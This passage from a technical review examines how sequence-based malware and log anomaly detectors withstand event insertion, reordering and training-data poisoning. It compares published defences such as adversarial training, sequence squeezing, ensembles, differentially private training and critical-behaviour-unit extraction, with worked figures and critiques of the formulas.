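| Transformer | 0.985 | 0.825 | 0.702 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.822 |
| Convolutional network | 0.978 | 0.778 | 0.633 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.774 |
| Autoencoder | 0.988 | 0.857 | 0.724 | 0.824 | 0.789 | 0.899 | 0.755 |

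The LSTM missed 0.8 per cent of malicious sequences in the original logs, 6.9 per cent at an injection rate of 5 per cent, and 39.3 per cent at the highest rate. The increase beyond 5 per cent was fairly steady, and no level of insertion was harmless. The F1 score of the critical-unit model that Zhan and colleagues propose as a defence stayed above 0.92.

The transformer kept the highest F1 of the four. This fits the idea that direct attention preserves distant events better than a state the network overwrites at each step, but one experiment on one dataset cannot establish the cause. The autoencoder retained the highest recall at 40 per cent but raised many more false alarms. Even before the attack, more than one in six of its alarms was false.

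Almost all the loss is in recall because the attack alters only malicious sequences. Each one that evades detection turns a true positive into a false negative. The benign sequences stay the same, so the number of false positives should not change. Because false positives are few, precision should fall only slightly as true positives decrease. An operator who monitored only precision would hardly notice the attack.

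The LSTM's precision rose, reaching 0.990 at 40 per cent insertion. Its figures imply about 18 false alarms per 1,000 malicious sequences at 0 per cent and about six at 40 per cent. If the number had stayed at 18, precision at 40 per cent would have been 0.971. The transformer and the convolutional network show a similar drop in false alarms, most of it between 0 and 5 per cent. Something other than the insertions must therefore have differed between the runs, perhaps the choice of benign sequences. The drop in false alarms has little effect on F1, and whatever caused it is far too small to explain the fall in recall.

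It is also unclear what kind of detector the LSTM baseline was. Zhan and colleagues cite DeepLog as its source, but they label whole sequences as benign or malicious and do not mention the top-k rule. If the detector had used that rule and raised an alarm at the first event outside the top k predictions, each insertion would have given it another chance to catch the malware. The steady loss of recall looks more like a classifier's response to malicious events being diluted by inserted ones, so these results provide little evidence about how next-event detectors respond to insertions.

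The figures are for individual windows, but a defender wants to know whether the malware was caught. A program usually produces several windows, and the tool could flag the program if any of them raises an alarm. If a program had five windows and the LSTM caught each independently with probability 0.607, it would catch the program with probability 1 − 0.393⁵, or about 99 per cent. A recall of 0.607 per window therefore does not mean that 39 per cent of the malware escapes. However, real windows from one program are not independent, and flagging a program on any one alarm also increases false alarms on benign programs. Zhan and colleagues used this rule when they tested apps from later years, but not in the insertion experiment.

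An attacker who can query the detector and adapt to its outputs should be able to do more damage with the same number of events.

### What a model loses by ignoring order

A model can resist reordering by ignoring order. If it only counts event types, it gives A, B, C and C, B, A the same score, so no rearrangement within its input can mislead it. For the same reason, it cannot detect an anomaly that lies only in the order. A program that checks a user's permission before opening a file may produce the same events in the same numbers as one that opens the file first, in which case the model would score both the same.

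The protection also applies only to reordering within a single input. If a log of events A to J is split into two windows of five, swapping E and F moves each into the other's window and changes the counts in both. Only a model that takes the whole log or session as input avoids this.

A less drastic solution would be to ignore only the differences in order that a working program could produce. If a program has five distinct events and the only requirement is that A comes before B, 60 of the 120 possible orders are feasible. A detector could give all 60 the same score and still flag the rest. This would require information about which events depend on each other, which event types alone often do not provide, because two file operations may or may not involve the same file.

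On the standard log datasets, detection performance drops very little when a model ignores the order of events. Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, trained a supervised transformer with and without positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each event's position in the sequence. Without it, the transformer treats the sequence as an unordered collection of events.

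| Dataset | F1 without positions | F1 with positions |
|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Blue Gene/L | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Spirit | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Thunderbird | 0.992 | 0.986 |

The largest difference was 0.006, and on logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer the version that ignored order did better. Wu and colleagues also found that a commonly used reimplementation of a transformer-based detector left out positional encoding. The tested version of a model may therefore not use the order of events, even if the published architecture does.

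Most anomalies in these datasets are visible in individual events. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) classified more than 99 per cent of the anomalies in Thunderbird and Spirit as visible in the event type, and found very similar results for Blue Gene/L. Similarly, ContraLog's context scores alone reached an F1 of at most 37 per cent on Blue Gene/L, while one score computed from each message without context reached 97 per cent. Detecting anomalies in HDFS depends more on the combination of events, but not necessarily on their order. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal event counts, achieved an F1 of 79.0 per cent there, against 75.6 for DeepLog and 83.1 for ContraLog. The support vector machine had the advantage of settings tuned on labelled examples.

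So these benchmarks can make a model that ignores event order look better than it would be against an attack whose steps each look normal on their own. They are also poorly suited to testing reordering, because a detector that relies on telltale events will pass whether or not it handles order well.

Ignoring order does not prevent dilution by inserted events, but some models that ignore order have withstood it fairly well. GuardOL, which Zhan and colleagues ran on the same Android data, classifies programs by how often selected events occur. Its F1 fell only from 0.933 at an injection rate of 5 per cent to 0.911 at 40 per cent. The LSTM scored higher than GuardOL at 5 per cent, with 0.961, but lower at 15 per cent, with 0.902 against 0.927. GuardOL's robustness is hard to credit to ignoring order alone, because it used only events that the critical-unit method had already selected as informative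 and so could disregard many of the inserted ones.

NLLog, the detector by Ndichu and colleagues, ignores order because it represents a whole session by a weighted average and passes the result to a classifier built from decision trees:

u = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the vector for the i-th message and wᵢ is larger when the message contains rare words. Swapping two messages leaves u unchanged. Adding benign messages moves u towards their vectors, but less if their words are common. In the earlier example with scores of 0.8 and 0.1, weights of 3 for the malicious events and 1 for the inserted ones would give an average of 0.625 instead of 0.45.

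Ndichu and colleagues padded anomalous sessions with benign messages at rates of up to 50 per cent. At that level, recall on HDFS fell from 100 to 93.5 per cent, leaving about 219 of 3,368 anomalous sessions undetected, while the false-positive rate stayed near 0.01 per cent. On Blue Gene/L, recall stayed above 92 per cent and F1 above 95 per cent. Padding also weakened the evidence that NLLog presents to analysts. Without padding, the 15 messages it ranked highest always included at least one labelled anomalous in the dataset, but with 25 per cent padding, they did so in 90 per cent of the Blue Gene/L sessions tested.

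These losses are much smaller than the LSTM's on Android logs, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. NLLog learned from labelled faults in datasets where the event type often reveals the anomaly, and benign padding cannot remove that event. Ndichu and colleagues call their averaging design "inherently vulnerable" to flooding with benign messages. They exclude attacks that are visible only in the order of events and recommend running a sequence-aware detector alongside NLLog.

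Researchers have rarely measured the effect of reordering alone. Zhan and colleagues tested insertions, as did Ndichu and colleagues, while Wu and colleagues removed position information from the model rather than rearranging the logs. *MoniLog* (2023) describes test logs in which up to 20 per cent of the events are unstable, but these mix shuffled messages with duplicated and badly parsed ones, so the effect of shuffling cannot be isolated. The most direct evidence comes from Dietz and colleagues, who moved single messages in normal HDFS sessions. They reported changes in anomaly score rather than detection rates, and nobody checked whether the system could have produced the new orders.

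## Defences that retrain the model or clean its input

A defender can retrain the model to score altered sequences correctly, or clean each sequence before the model scores it. Most methods of both kinds come from image recognition, and they do not always transfer well. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compares twelve attacks and four defences on two malware datasets and reports that every defence except adversarial training works less well on malware than on images.

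### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered sequences to the training data under their correct labels. In its full form it is a min-max problem, in which the defender minimises the largest loss that an attacker can cause. For a supervised sequence classifier with weights θ, the defender looks for the θ that minimises:

Σ L(θ; x, benign) + Σ max L(θ; x′, malicious)

The first sum runs over the benign training sequences and the second over the malicious ones. For each malicious x, the maximum is taken over the feasible modified versions x′ in F(x) whose cost c(x, x′) is within the budget b. L is the loss, usually −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Benign sequences stay unchanged because the attacker in this threat model only disguises malware.

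The training loop alternates between attack and defence:

1. Take a batch of benign and malicious sequences.
2. For each malicious sequence, search the feasible changes within the budget for the one with the highest loss under the current weights.
3. Label the altered sequence malicious, like its original.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered malicious sequences and the unaltered benign ones.
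5. Return to step 1 and search again, because different changes may now succeed.

Suppose a classifier scores three feasible variants of a malicious sequence, giving them probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 of being malicious. Their losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, so training uses the third variant, which has the highest loss. After the update, the third variant's probability may rise to 0.80 while the second's falls to 0.45, so the next round trains on the second. A defender who generated altered sequences only at the start would miss this new weakness.

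The search in step 2 is the difficult part because a window of 140 events drawn from 314 types can turn into about 44,000 different sequences after one insertion and nearly a billion after two. Defenders therefore replace the exact maximum with the best result of one particular attack, and the classifier learns to resist the changes that attack produces. It may still fail on a kind of change the attack doesn't make, such as reordering, or on a higher injection rate.

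The label in step 3 is correct only if the altered program still does what the attacker wants. If the search replaces the events that did the damage, labelling the result malicious teaches the classifier to flag harmless behaviour. Attacks that only insert events mostly avoid this problem, but training on malicious sequences padded with benign fragments may make the classifier treat those fragments as suspicious wherever they occur, causing false alarms on unaltered logs.

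Next-event detectors train only on normal logs, so their training data contains no malicious sequences to alter. Training them on altered normal logs should reduce false alarms from harmless variation, but would also widen the range of events they accept.

Rosenberg and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues tested adversarial training on behaviour logs, but both groups left out much of this loop. Rosenberg and colleagues generated altered sequences once, used them to replace 14,000 of 27,000 malicious training samples, and retrained the model. Zhan and colleagues added sequences from their random-insertion attack, which does not search for a worst case. Neither group describes running a new search as the model's weights change. Their results show the effect of adding altered samples to the training data, but they are weak evidence about the full min-max method.

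### Microsoft's work on emulated malware

Researchers at Microsoft tried other ways of hardening a model at about the same time. Their data came from the company's anti-malware engine, which runs a suspicious file in a lightweight emulator and records its API calls. Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, reduced each of 2.4 million files to 50,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether a particular run of three API calls occurred. They then tested three defences:

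- Distillation trains one network and then trains another to reproduce its probabilities. Both networks divide their raw outputs z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities, p = softmax(z/T). A high T spreads the probability more evenly between the labels and should make the second network less sensitive to any single feature.
- Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the training loss. Smaller weights should also make the output change more gradually.
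- An ensemble trains three or five networks separately and flags a file if most of them call it malicious.

The simulated attacker knew all the weights and changed one feature at a time. After 20 changes, the ensemble had prevented the most evasions, followed by distillation at T = 10. The network trained with weight decay did no better than the undefended one. Adding hidden layers made the networks harder to evade but barely changed their error rate on unaltered files.

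It is uncertain how far these results apply to behaviour logs, because Stokes and colleagues altered feature vectors and did not produce working programs. They assume that a malware author could reimplement whatever code led to detection. But inserting one event in the middle of a log breaks up two runs of three events and creates three new runs, so a malware author usually cannot change one of these features without changing others.

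In *Robust Neural Malware Detection Models for Emulation Sequence Learning*, Agrawal, Stokes and colleagues (2018) used whole event sequences from 634,249 files. They call a model "robust" if it can cope with malware that varies its API calls or delays its malicious activity. They did not train any model on adversarial sequences or test any attacks. They describe defences for recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, as an open research topic.

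To deal with varied calls, they mapped API calls that do the same job to a single high-level event, which left a vocabulary of 156. Replacing a call with an equivalent one therefore doesn't change the sequence. To deal with delays, they built a model that could read logs of any length, whereas earlier models read at most 200 events. It splits the log into chunks, condenses each chunk with convolutional filters and pooling, and runs an LSTM over the condensed sequence. Another pooling layer then keeps the strongest response from any step of the LSTM.

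At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, this model caught 83.5 per cent of the malware. A single-layer LSTM with pooling, which used at most 256 events, caught 76.5 per cent, and one that relied only on its final state caught 68.4 per cent. The gain from pooling is consistent with later events diluting or overwriting earlier evidence. The long-sequence model's further gain is harder to attribute to reading the whole log, because that model also added convolutional filters.

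Agrawal and colleagues discarded any event sequence that appeared with both a benign and a malicious label. Event types alone cannot separate harmless programs from malware in these cases, so the detection rates are probably somewhat too high.

### Sequence squeezing

Rosenberg and colleagues compared six defences in 2019 and published the one they favoured, sequence squeezing, separately in 2021. Sequence squeezing automatically merges equivalent events and tests for suspicious changes in the model's score.

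The classifier under attack was an LSTM that read windows of 140 API calls drawn from 314 types. Squeezing first uses GloVe, a method that places words with similar contexts close together, to compute a 32-number embedding for each type of call. It then merges the two closest embeddings into their weighted average and repeats this until 157 groups remain. Each group takes the name of the member nearest its centre, so the classifier can read the squeezed sequence without retraining. The groups brought together text-encoding variants of the same function, as well as different functions that do the same job.

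The defence scores both the original sequence x and its squeezed version s(x). It treats x as adversarial if the two scores f(x) and f(s(x)) differ by more than a threshold:

threshold = max |f(x) − f(s(x))| over all x in the training set

Here the threshold was 0.18. By construction, no training sequence exceeds it, although a single unusual training sequence can raise it for everyone.

If an attacker replaces an event with another from the same group, squeezing undoes the change completely, because s(x′) = s(x). Squeezing cannot remove an inserted event or restore the original order, so detecting these changes depends on comparing the model's scores before and after squeezing. This should work when the inserted events fool the model because of their exact type, since near equivalents would not have the same effect. If the inserted events look benign to the model both before and after squeezing,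 both scores stay low and the defence raises no alarm.

Reducing the number of groups from half the original vocabulary size to a third merged unrelated events and lowered accuracy by 7 per cent. With two thirds, squeezing caught 5 per cent fewer adversarial sequences than with half. Training requires only the clustering and one pass over the training set, but every input needs two scores instead of one.

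### Replacing the input with a clean sequence

Defense Sequence-GAN discards the suspicious sequence and classifies a similar artificial one instead. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce realistic samples and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The discriminator can guide an image generator through small adjustments to its output, but events are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used SeqGAN, which treats the discriminator's score as a reward for each event the generator chooses.

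One defence trains one generator on benign sequences and another on malicious ones, and each produces 200 sequences. For every input, the defence finds the nearest of these 400 sequences and classifies that sequence instead of the input. The generators are meant to learn only unaltered behaviour, so that the nearest sequence lacks the attacker's changes. The method takes a lot of computation because it involves training two GANs, then generating and comparing hundreds of sequences. GANs are also notoriously unstable to train.

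The nearest-neighbour defence does the same with real sequences. It finds the training sequence closest to the input and returns the classifier's score for that sequence. It needs no additional training but must compare every input with the whole training set.

Both defences can undo a change only if the altered sequence stays closer to a malicious example than to a benign one, as measured by Euclidean distance. If they compare sequences as one-hot vectors, the classifier's input format, the distance depends only on the number of positions where the events differ. One early insertion shifts every later event, so it can count as nearly 140 changes. These defences should therefore handle substitutions much better than insertions, but every attack in the experiment used insertions.

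Edit distance would avoid the misalignment, but the standard algorithm takes about 20,000 steps to compare two windows of this length. The nearest-neighbour defence would need about a billion steps to compare each input with one window from each of the 54,000 programs in the training set.

### Ensembles and adversarial signatures

Rosenberg and colleagues also built ensembles of nine LSTMs and averaged their scores. In the simplest version, the models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. In a bagging version, each model trained on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so it saw about 63 per cent of the sequences. In a subsequence ensemble, each model received a different stretch of the log, with starting points ten events apart.

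A subsequence ensemble should resist local changes because a model whose stretch of the log contains no inserted events still receives purely malicious behaviour. However, the stretches overlap so much that dozens of events in the middle lie within all nine, and an insertion there reaches every model. Each model receives the insertion at a different position, which may be enough to disrupt an attack tuned to one alignment. None of the ensembles removes the altered events, and each takes about nine times as long to train and run as a single model.

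Another defence, called adversarial signatures, flags any input containing a run of five consecutive events that occurs in known adversarial sequences but never in the benign training data. Runs of four events wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the test set, while runs of six missed 15 per cent more adversarial sequences. Like adversarial training, this method needs examples of the attack in advance.

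### Results of the 2019 comparison

The attackers could insert up to 93 events into each window. A white-box attack used the classifier's gradients to choose them, a black-box attack used a substitute model, and a random attack chose them without guidance. Adversarial recall is the share of altered malicious sequences that the classifier or the defence caught. The first row is derived from the attacks' success rates against the undefended LSTM, and the other rows show some of the defences.

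| Defence | Adversarial recall, white-box | Black-box | Random | Accuracy on unaltered programs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 77.0% | 91.8% | 0.89% |
| Adversarial training | 48.3% | 12.4% | 99.1% | 91.8% | 0.91% |
| Sequence squeezing | 87.0% | 48.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 0.99% |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 50.5% | 57.4% | 97.4% | 64.6% | 3.85% |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.8% | 56.1% | 40.6% | 87.9% | 1.32% |
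| Plain ensemble | 47.9% | 73.0% | 84.5% | 92.6% | 0.81% |
| Subsequence ensemble | 86.3% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 92.3% | 0.84% |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.4% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 91.8% | 0.89% |

Rosenberg and colleagues state in summary that the defences cut the attack's success rate from 99.9 to 15 per cent, a figure that applies to the better defences against the white-box attack. Even the best defence let through about a quarter of the sequences altered by the black-box attack, which is more realistic for most attackers. All these figures assume an attacker who ignores the defence. Adaptive attacks, which account for it, reduced recall to between 11 and 39 per cent, and recall was highest with squeezing.

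Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on clean data, but the trained model detected only 12.4 per cent of the sequences from the black-box attack, even though half of its adversarial training samples came from that attack. Adding such samples to the plain ensemble's training data helped only against random insertions and made no measurable difference to its recall on white-box or black-box attacks.

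Defense Sequence-GAN looks moderately effective against altered malware, but it missed about two thirds of the unaltered malware. This figure follows from its accuracy of 64.6 per cent, with 3.85 per cent false positives, on a test set containing equal numbers of benign and malicious programs. Some of the generated sequences repeated a single event, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the generators had failed to learn what real sequences look like.

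The nearest-neighbour defence lowered detection of randomly padded malware from 77.0 to 40.6 per cent. The many random insertions probably moved the sequences closer to benign training samples than to malicious ones.

The accuracy and false-positive figures imply that, with squeezing, the share of unaltered malware that the detector missed rose from 15.5 to 17.4 per cent. Squeezing could not have had this effect if it only added alarms, so the final verdict must sometimes have come from the squeezed sequence.

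Rosenberg and colleagues preferred squeezing because it gave good white-box recall with little extra computing. Ensembles were the better choice where the amount of computing did not matter, and most of them improved accuracy on unaltered programs. It is unclear how accurate the undefended LSTM was, because the appendix reports 98.3 per cent but the comparison of defences uses a baseline of 91.8 per cent.

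### The 2025 retest

Zhan and colleagues tested three of these defences on the Android data described earlier, with generated benign fragments inserted at random positions. The table compares them with two of the undefended models.

| Model or defence | F1 at 5% injection | F1 at 20% | F1 at 40% | Recall at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended LSTM | 0.961 | 0.883 | 0.753 | 0.607 |
| Undefended transformer | 0.968 | 0.901 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
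| Sequence squeezing | 0.964 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.719 |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.826 | 0.717 |
| Adversarial training | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.850 | 0.771 |

At an injection rate of 40 per cent, squeezing and Defense Sequence-GAN both reached an F1 of 0.826, against 0.822 for an undefended transformer. Zhan and colleagues do not name the classifier used with the defences, so it is unclear how much they helped. All three defences brought a real improvement if it was the LSTM, but if it was the transformer, squeezing and Defense Sequence-GAN barely helped, and were slightly harmful at lower injection rates.

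Adversarial training performed best, although it had performed poorly in 2019. Its altered training samples came from the same insertion procedure as the test samples, so the experiment did not test it against unfamiliar changes. Even with this advantage, it missed 23 per cent of the malicious sequences at the highest injection rate.

Adversarial training also raised more false alarms. At 5 per cent injection, its precision and recall imply about 39 false alarms per 1,000 malicious sequences, compared with 14 for squeezing and seven or eight for the undefended LSTM and transformer. Zhan and colleagues attribute the weakness of adversarial training to the similarity between the altered samples and normal ones, and the false alarms fit that explanation. They did not report how the three defences performed without insertions, so the full effect on clean logs is unknown.

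Squeezing may have done worse here than in the earlier figures because generated benign fragments still look benign after similar events have been merged. Events picked for their exact effect on a classifier may lose that effect when merged. The implementation may also have been incomplete, since Zhan and colleagues describe the clustering but not the comparison between the scores of the original and squeezed sequences. That comparison is the only part of the method that can respond to insertions.

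The other two defences in the comparison, GuardOL and the critical-unit model, both kept an F1 above 0.91 at 40 per cent injection.

### Private training against contaminated data

Retraining can also protect a model against poisoning. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, adapted a technique designed to keep personal records confidential. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models:

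Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one training record hardly changes which model the training is likely to produce. A model trained this way should not memorise a few malicious sequences hidden among normal ones, so it should still score them as anomalous.

Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example, which determines how to change the weights to reduce the loss. The private version shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the gradients in the batch, and adds Gaussian noise of scale σ before updating the weights. The limit caps how much an unusual example can contribute to each update, and the noise obscures part of that contribution.

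The tests with contaminated data used images. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits had to recognise letters as anomalies even though its training set contained some letters. Du, Jia and Song measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. When letters made up 10 per cent of the training set, private training raised this area from 68.1 to 97.5 per cent. The best amount of noise increased with the contamination, but with too much noise the model failed to learn properly.

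They also tested a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that makes the model mislabel any image carrying it. With the pattern in 1 per cent of the training images, the attack succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time. Limiting the gradients without adding noise cut this to 0.35 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 98.95 to 97.84 per cent. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from limiting each example's influence rather than from the noise.

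For behaviour logs, Du, Jia and Song trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal HDFS sessions, so the experiment tested whether private training improves detection in general, not whether it withstands contamination. With σ = 1 and k = 18, the private model missed 383 abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged 762 normal ones. With σ = 0.25 and k = 15, it missed 123 and wrongly flagged 1,040. The original DeepLog paper reported 619 missed and 833 wrongly flagged.

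The paper reports an F1 of about 96.3 per cent for both private models and at most 93.8 per cent for its own run of DeepLog. But its published error counts imply an F1 of 95.7 per cent for the original DeepLog and 96.6 per cent for both private versions, a smaller improvement of about one point. The fall in missed anomalies is still considerable, but an epoch of private training could take up to 80 times as long.

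The larger values of k might also help an evasive attacker. At k = 18, DeepLog accepts more than half of the 29 event types at every step, which gives the attacker many events to choose from when inserting. The noise may compensate by pushing truly abnormal events further down the ranking, as Du, Jia and Song suggest, but they did not test altered sequences.

They support the method with a theorem about a training set that contains n normal examples and c outliers. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and an ideal model's loss on an outlier exceeds its average loss on normal data by at least T. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, the private model's expected loss on an outlier exceeds its expected loss on normal data by at least:

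T − 2 × [ ξ + √( n(e^ε − 1 + δ)² × log(2/γ) / 2 ) + e^(cε) − 1 + c × e^(cε) × δ ]

The term ξ measures how far the private model falls short of the ideal one, and it grows as privacy becomes stricter. The other terms shrink as ε and δ decrease, so a moderate amount of noise works best. Because c appears together with ε, a training set with more outliers needs stricter privacy.

The theorem explains the pattern in the image experiments but gives no guarantee at realistic settings. For n = 4,855 and γ = 0.05, the square-root term alone makes the bound negative once ε exceeds about 0.005, even if T is 1, its largest possible value. Training with noise scales such as 0.25 or 1 normally gives a far larger ε.

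Dietz and colleagues contaminated a behaviour log by relabelling some abnormal HDFS sessions as normal, then trained ContraLog on the result. Contamination of up to 2 per cent did moderate damage, but at 5 per cent F1 dropped to 62.1 per cent, from about 83 in their main experiment. They chose the relabelled sessions at random, and an attacker who picked them deliberately could presumably do as much harm with fewer. Private training might prevent some of this loss, but Du, Jia and Song never tried it on a contaminated behaviour log.

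## Learning critical behaviour units

A defender can keep only the parts of an altered log that help to tell malicious programs from benign ones, instead of repairing the log. Zhan and colleagues base their critical-unit model, first published in *IEEE Transactions on Computers* in November 2023, on this idea. They look for behaviour units, which are short ordered groups of events that serve one purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file. A unit is critical if it separates malicious from benign sequences well. If the classifier reads only the events in critical units, most of what an attacker inserts should never reach it.

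An earlier defence also kept only the informative parts of a log. Naval, Laxmi and colleagues (2015), in *Employing Program Semantics for Malware Detection*, turned each program's log into a graph whose nodes are the types of system call. The edge from call i to call j carries a transition probability:

ρᵢⱼ = (number of times j directly follows i) / (number of times any call directly follows i)

Naval and colleagues kept the paths through this graph that carry most of the information and classified programs by numerical features of those paths. They report an accuracy of about 95 per cent and consistent performance after they inserted thousands of unrelated calls. But insertions change the graph. If call j follows call i all ten times that i occurs, the edge from i to j has a probability of 1, and inserting another call between them four of those times lowers it to 0.6. Naval and colleagues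 also rely partly on malware authors being unable to see the features directly, which would not stop an attacker who obtained the detector. The critical-unit model avoids the problem with insertions because it ignores gaps between calls when it looks for a unit.

### Selecting the units

Selection starts with labelled, unaltered sequences. Every run of at least three consecutive events, up to a chosen maximum length, is a candidate. A sequence of m events contains m − l + 1 runs of length l, so a sequence of 100 events yields 756 candidates between 3 and 10 events long. Each candidate takes the label of the sequence it came from, so a harmless file read inside a malicious program counts as malicious.

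To rank the candidates, Zhan and colleagues borrow the shapelet from research on numerical time series. A shapelet, as *Bake off redux* (2023) defines it, is a short stretch of a series whose presence or absence helps to tell classes apart, wherever in the series it occurs. The distance between a shapelet S = (s₁, …, s_L) and a sequence I is the smallest distance to any stretch R of I with the same length:

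d(I, S) = min over R of Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)²

The original shapelet method scores a candidate by information gain, which measures how much splitting the sequences by their distance from the candidate reduces uncertainty about their labels. For example, if a distance threshold splits 10 malicious and 10 benign sequences so that 9 malicious and 1 benign fall on the near side, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. A candidate equally common in both classes has zero gain. A full search is slow because it compares every candidate with every sequence, and its running time grows with the cube of the sequence length.

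Zhan and colleagues therefore use the learned shapelet model from *Learning time-series shapelets* (2014). It treats J shapelets as adjustable numbers and trains them together with a linear classifier, whose output for a sequence I is:

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wⱼ d(I, Sⱼ)

A negative weight wⱼ means that a sequence looks more malicious the closer it comes to shapelet j. With y = 1 for malicious and y = 0 for benign, the loss for one sequence is:

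L(y, ŷ) = −y ln σ(ŷ) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(ŷ)), where σ(ŷ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ŷ))

The function σ turns the linear output into a probability. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all N sequences plus a weight-decay penalty (α/N) Σ wⱼ².

Gradient descent cannot work directly with the minimum in the distance formula, because a minimum is not smooth. Lipiński, in *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, sets out the usual solution, which replaces the minimum with a weighted average of the distances D₁, D₂, … at all positions:

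soft minimum = Σ Dⱼ e^(βDⱼ) / Σ e^(βDⱼ)

When β is strongly negative, the smallest distance gets almost all the weight. For example, with β = −2 and distances of 1 and 4, the soft minimum is 1.007. Training can then adjust every number in every shapelet in small steps. Learned shapelets usually start as cluster averages of real stretches, but *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016) notes that they need not end up as stretches of the training data.

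The trained shapelets are not themselves the critical units. Zhan and colleagues pass each candidate W through the trained model and compare the output with the candidate's label:

ξ = y − ŷ(W)

The closer ξ is to 0, the higher the quality. For each sequence in turn, the algorithm sorts the candidates by quality, removes self-similar ones and merges the rest into a running list of the best k. The paper does not give values for k, the maximum unit length or the number of shapelets.

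This score, as published, is flawed because the label is 0 or 1, but ŷ is the linear output, which can be any number. Training pushes ŷ far above 0 for malicious sequences and far below 0 for benign ones. The table shows the effect for four invented candidates.

| Candidate's label | ŷ | Probability of malicious, σ(ŷ) | ξ as published | y − σ(ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 0.993 | −4 | 0.007 |
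| Malicious | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Benign | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Benign | −5 | 0.007 | 5 | −0.007 |

The published formula gives a perfect score to a benign candidate that the model cannot classify, and a poor score to the two candidates that it classifies with near certainty. Using σ(ŷ) instead of ŷ would fix this. The formula may contain a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method from the paper would select the wrong units.

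Each copy of a candidate is also scored separately. If the same run of events occurs in both classes and has ŷ = 1, its malicious copy gets a perfect score even though the run does not distinguish the classes. Information gain would have ruled it out. Candidates also differ from the full sequences on which the model was trained. A short candidate has fewer positions where a shapelet can match, so its distance to the shapelet is never smaller than that of the sequence it came from.

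### Distances between event codes

Shapelets were designed for measurements such as temperatures, where 20 is closer to 21 than to 50. The critical-unit method's formulas represent each event by a single number, but event types are names, and the numbers assigned to them are arbitrary.

Suppose events A to H are coded as 1 to 8, so the unit D, C, H becomes (4, 3, 8). Its squared distance is 1 from D, C, G and 49 from D, C, A, although each differs from it by one event. Swapping the codes of A and G would swap the two distances without changing any program's behaviour.

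Normalisation can make this worse. Shapelet methods commonly subtract the mean from each subsequence and divide by its standard deviation, so that only its shape matters. Zhan and colleagues mention normalised subsequences but give no formula. With the common method, A, B, C and F, G, H both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the distance between them is zero even though they share no event.

Training changes shapelet values in small steps, so it can also leave a value at 4.6, which lies between events D and E and represents no event. *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* (2020) proposes a penalty that keeps each learned shapelet close to some training sample. This would make the shapelets look more like real sequences, but they would still depend on how the events are numbered.

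One-hot vectors would solve the problem, because the squared distance between two different one-hot vectors is always 2. D, C, G and D, C, A would then be equally far from D, C, H. Learned embeddings would also work and could place events with similar functions close together. The method computes such embeddings, but only after selecting the units.

The arbitrary codes affect only the choice of units, since later steps match events exactly and classify them by their embeddings. The good results described below therefore don't show that the selection works as intended. Picking k units at random, or taking the k most frequent runs, might filter the log almost as well, but Zhan and colleagues did not test either.

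### Extracting units from a log

Once the critical units are known, the detector searches each new sequence for them. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of events that occurs in the same order in two sequences, with any gaps. For a unit x of length n and a sequence y of length m, M(i, j) is the LCS length of the first i events of x and the first j events of y:

- M(i, j) = 0 if i = 0 or j = 0;
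- M(i, j) = M(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if xᵢ = yⱼ;
- M(i, j) = max(M(i − 1, j), M(i, j − 1)) otherwise.

The sequence contains the whole unit exactly when M(n, m) = n. Zhan and colleagues give an example with the units DCH, BGA and DF and the sequence DEBGECHA. The calculation for DCH is as follows.

| | D | E | B | G | E | C | H | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
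| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last entry is 3, the length of the unit, so the sequence contains DCH, at positions 1, 6 and 7. It also contains BGA, at positions 3, 4 and 8. It does not contain DF, because it has no F and so the LCS length is only 1. The detector keeps the events that belong to a complete unit, in their original order, and deletes the others. Here it deletes both Es, leaving DBGCHA.

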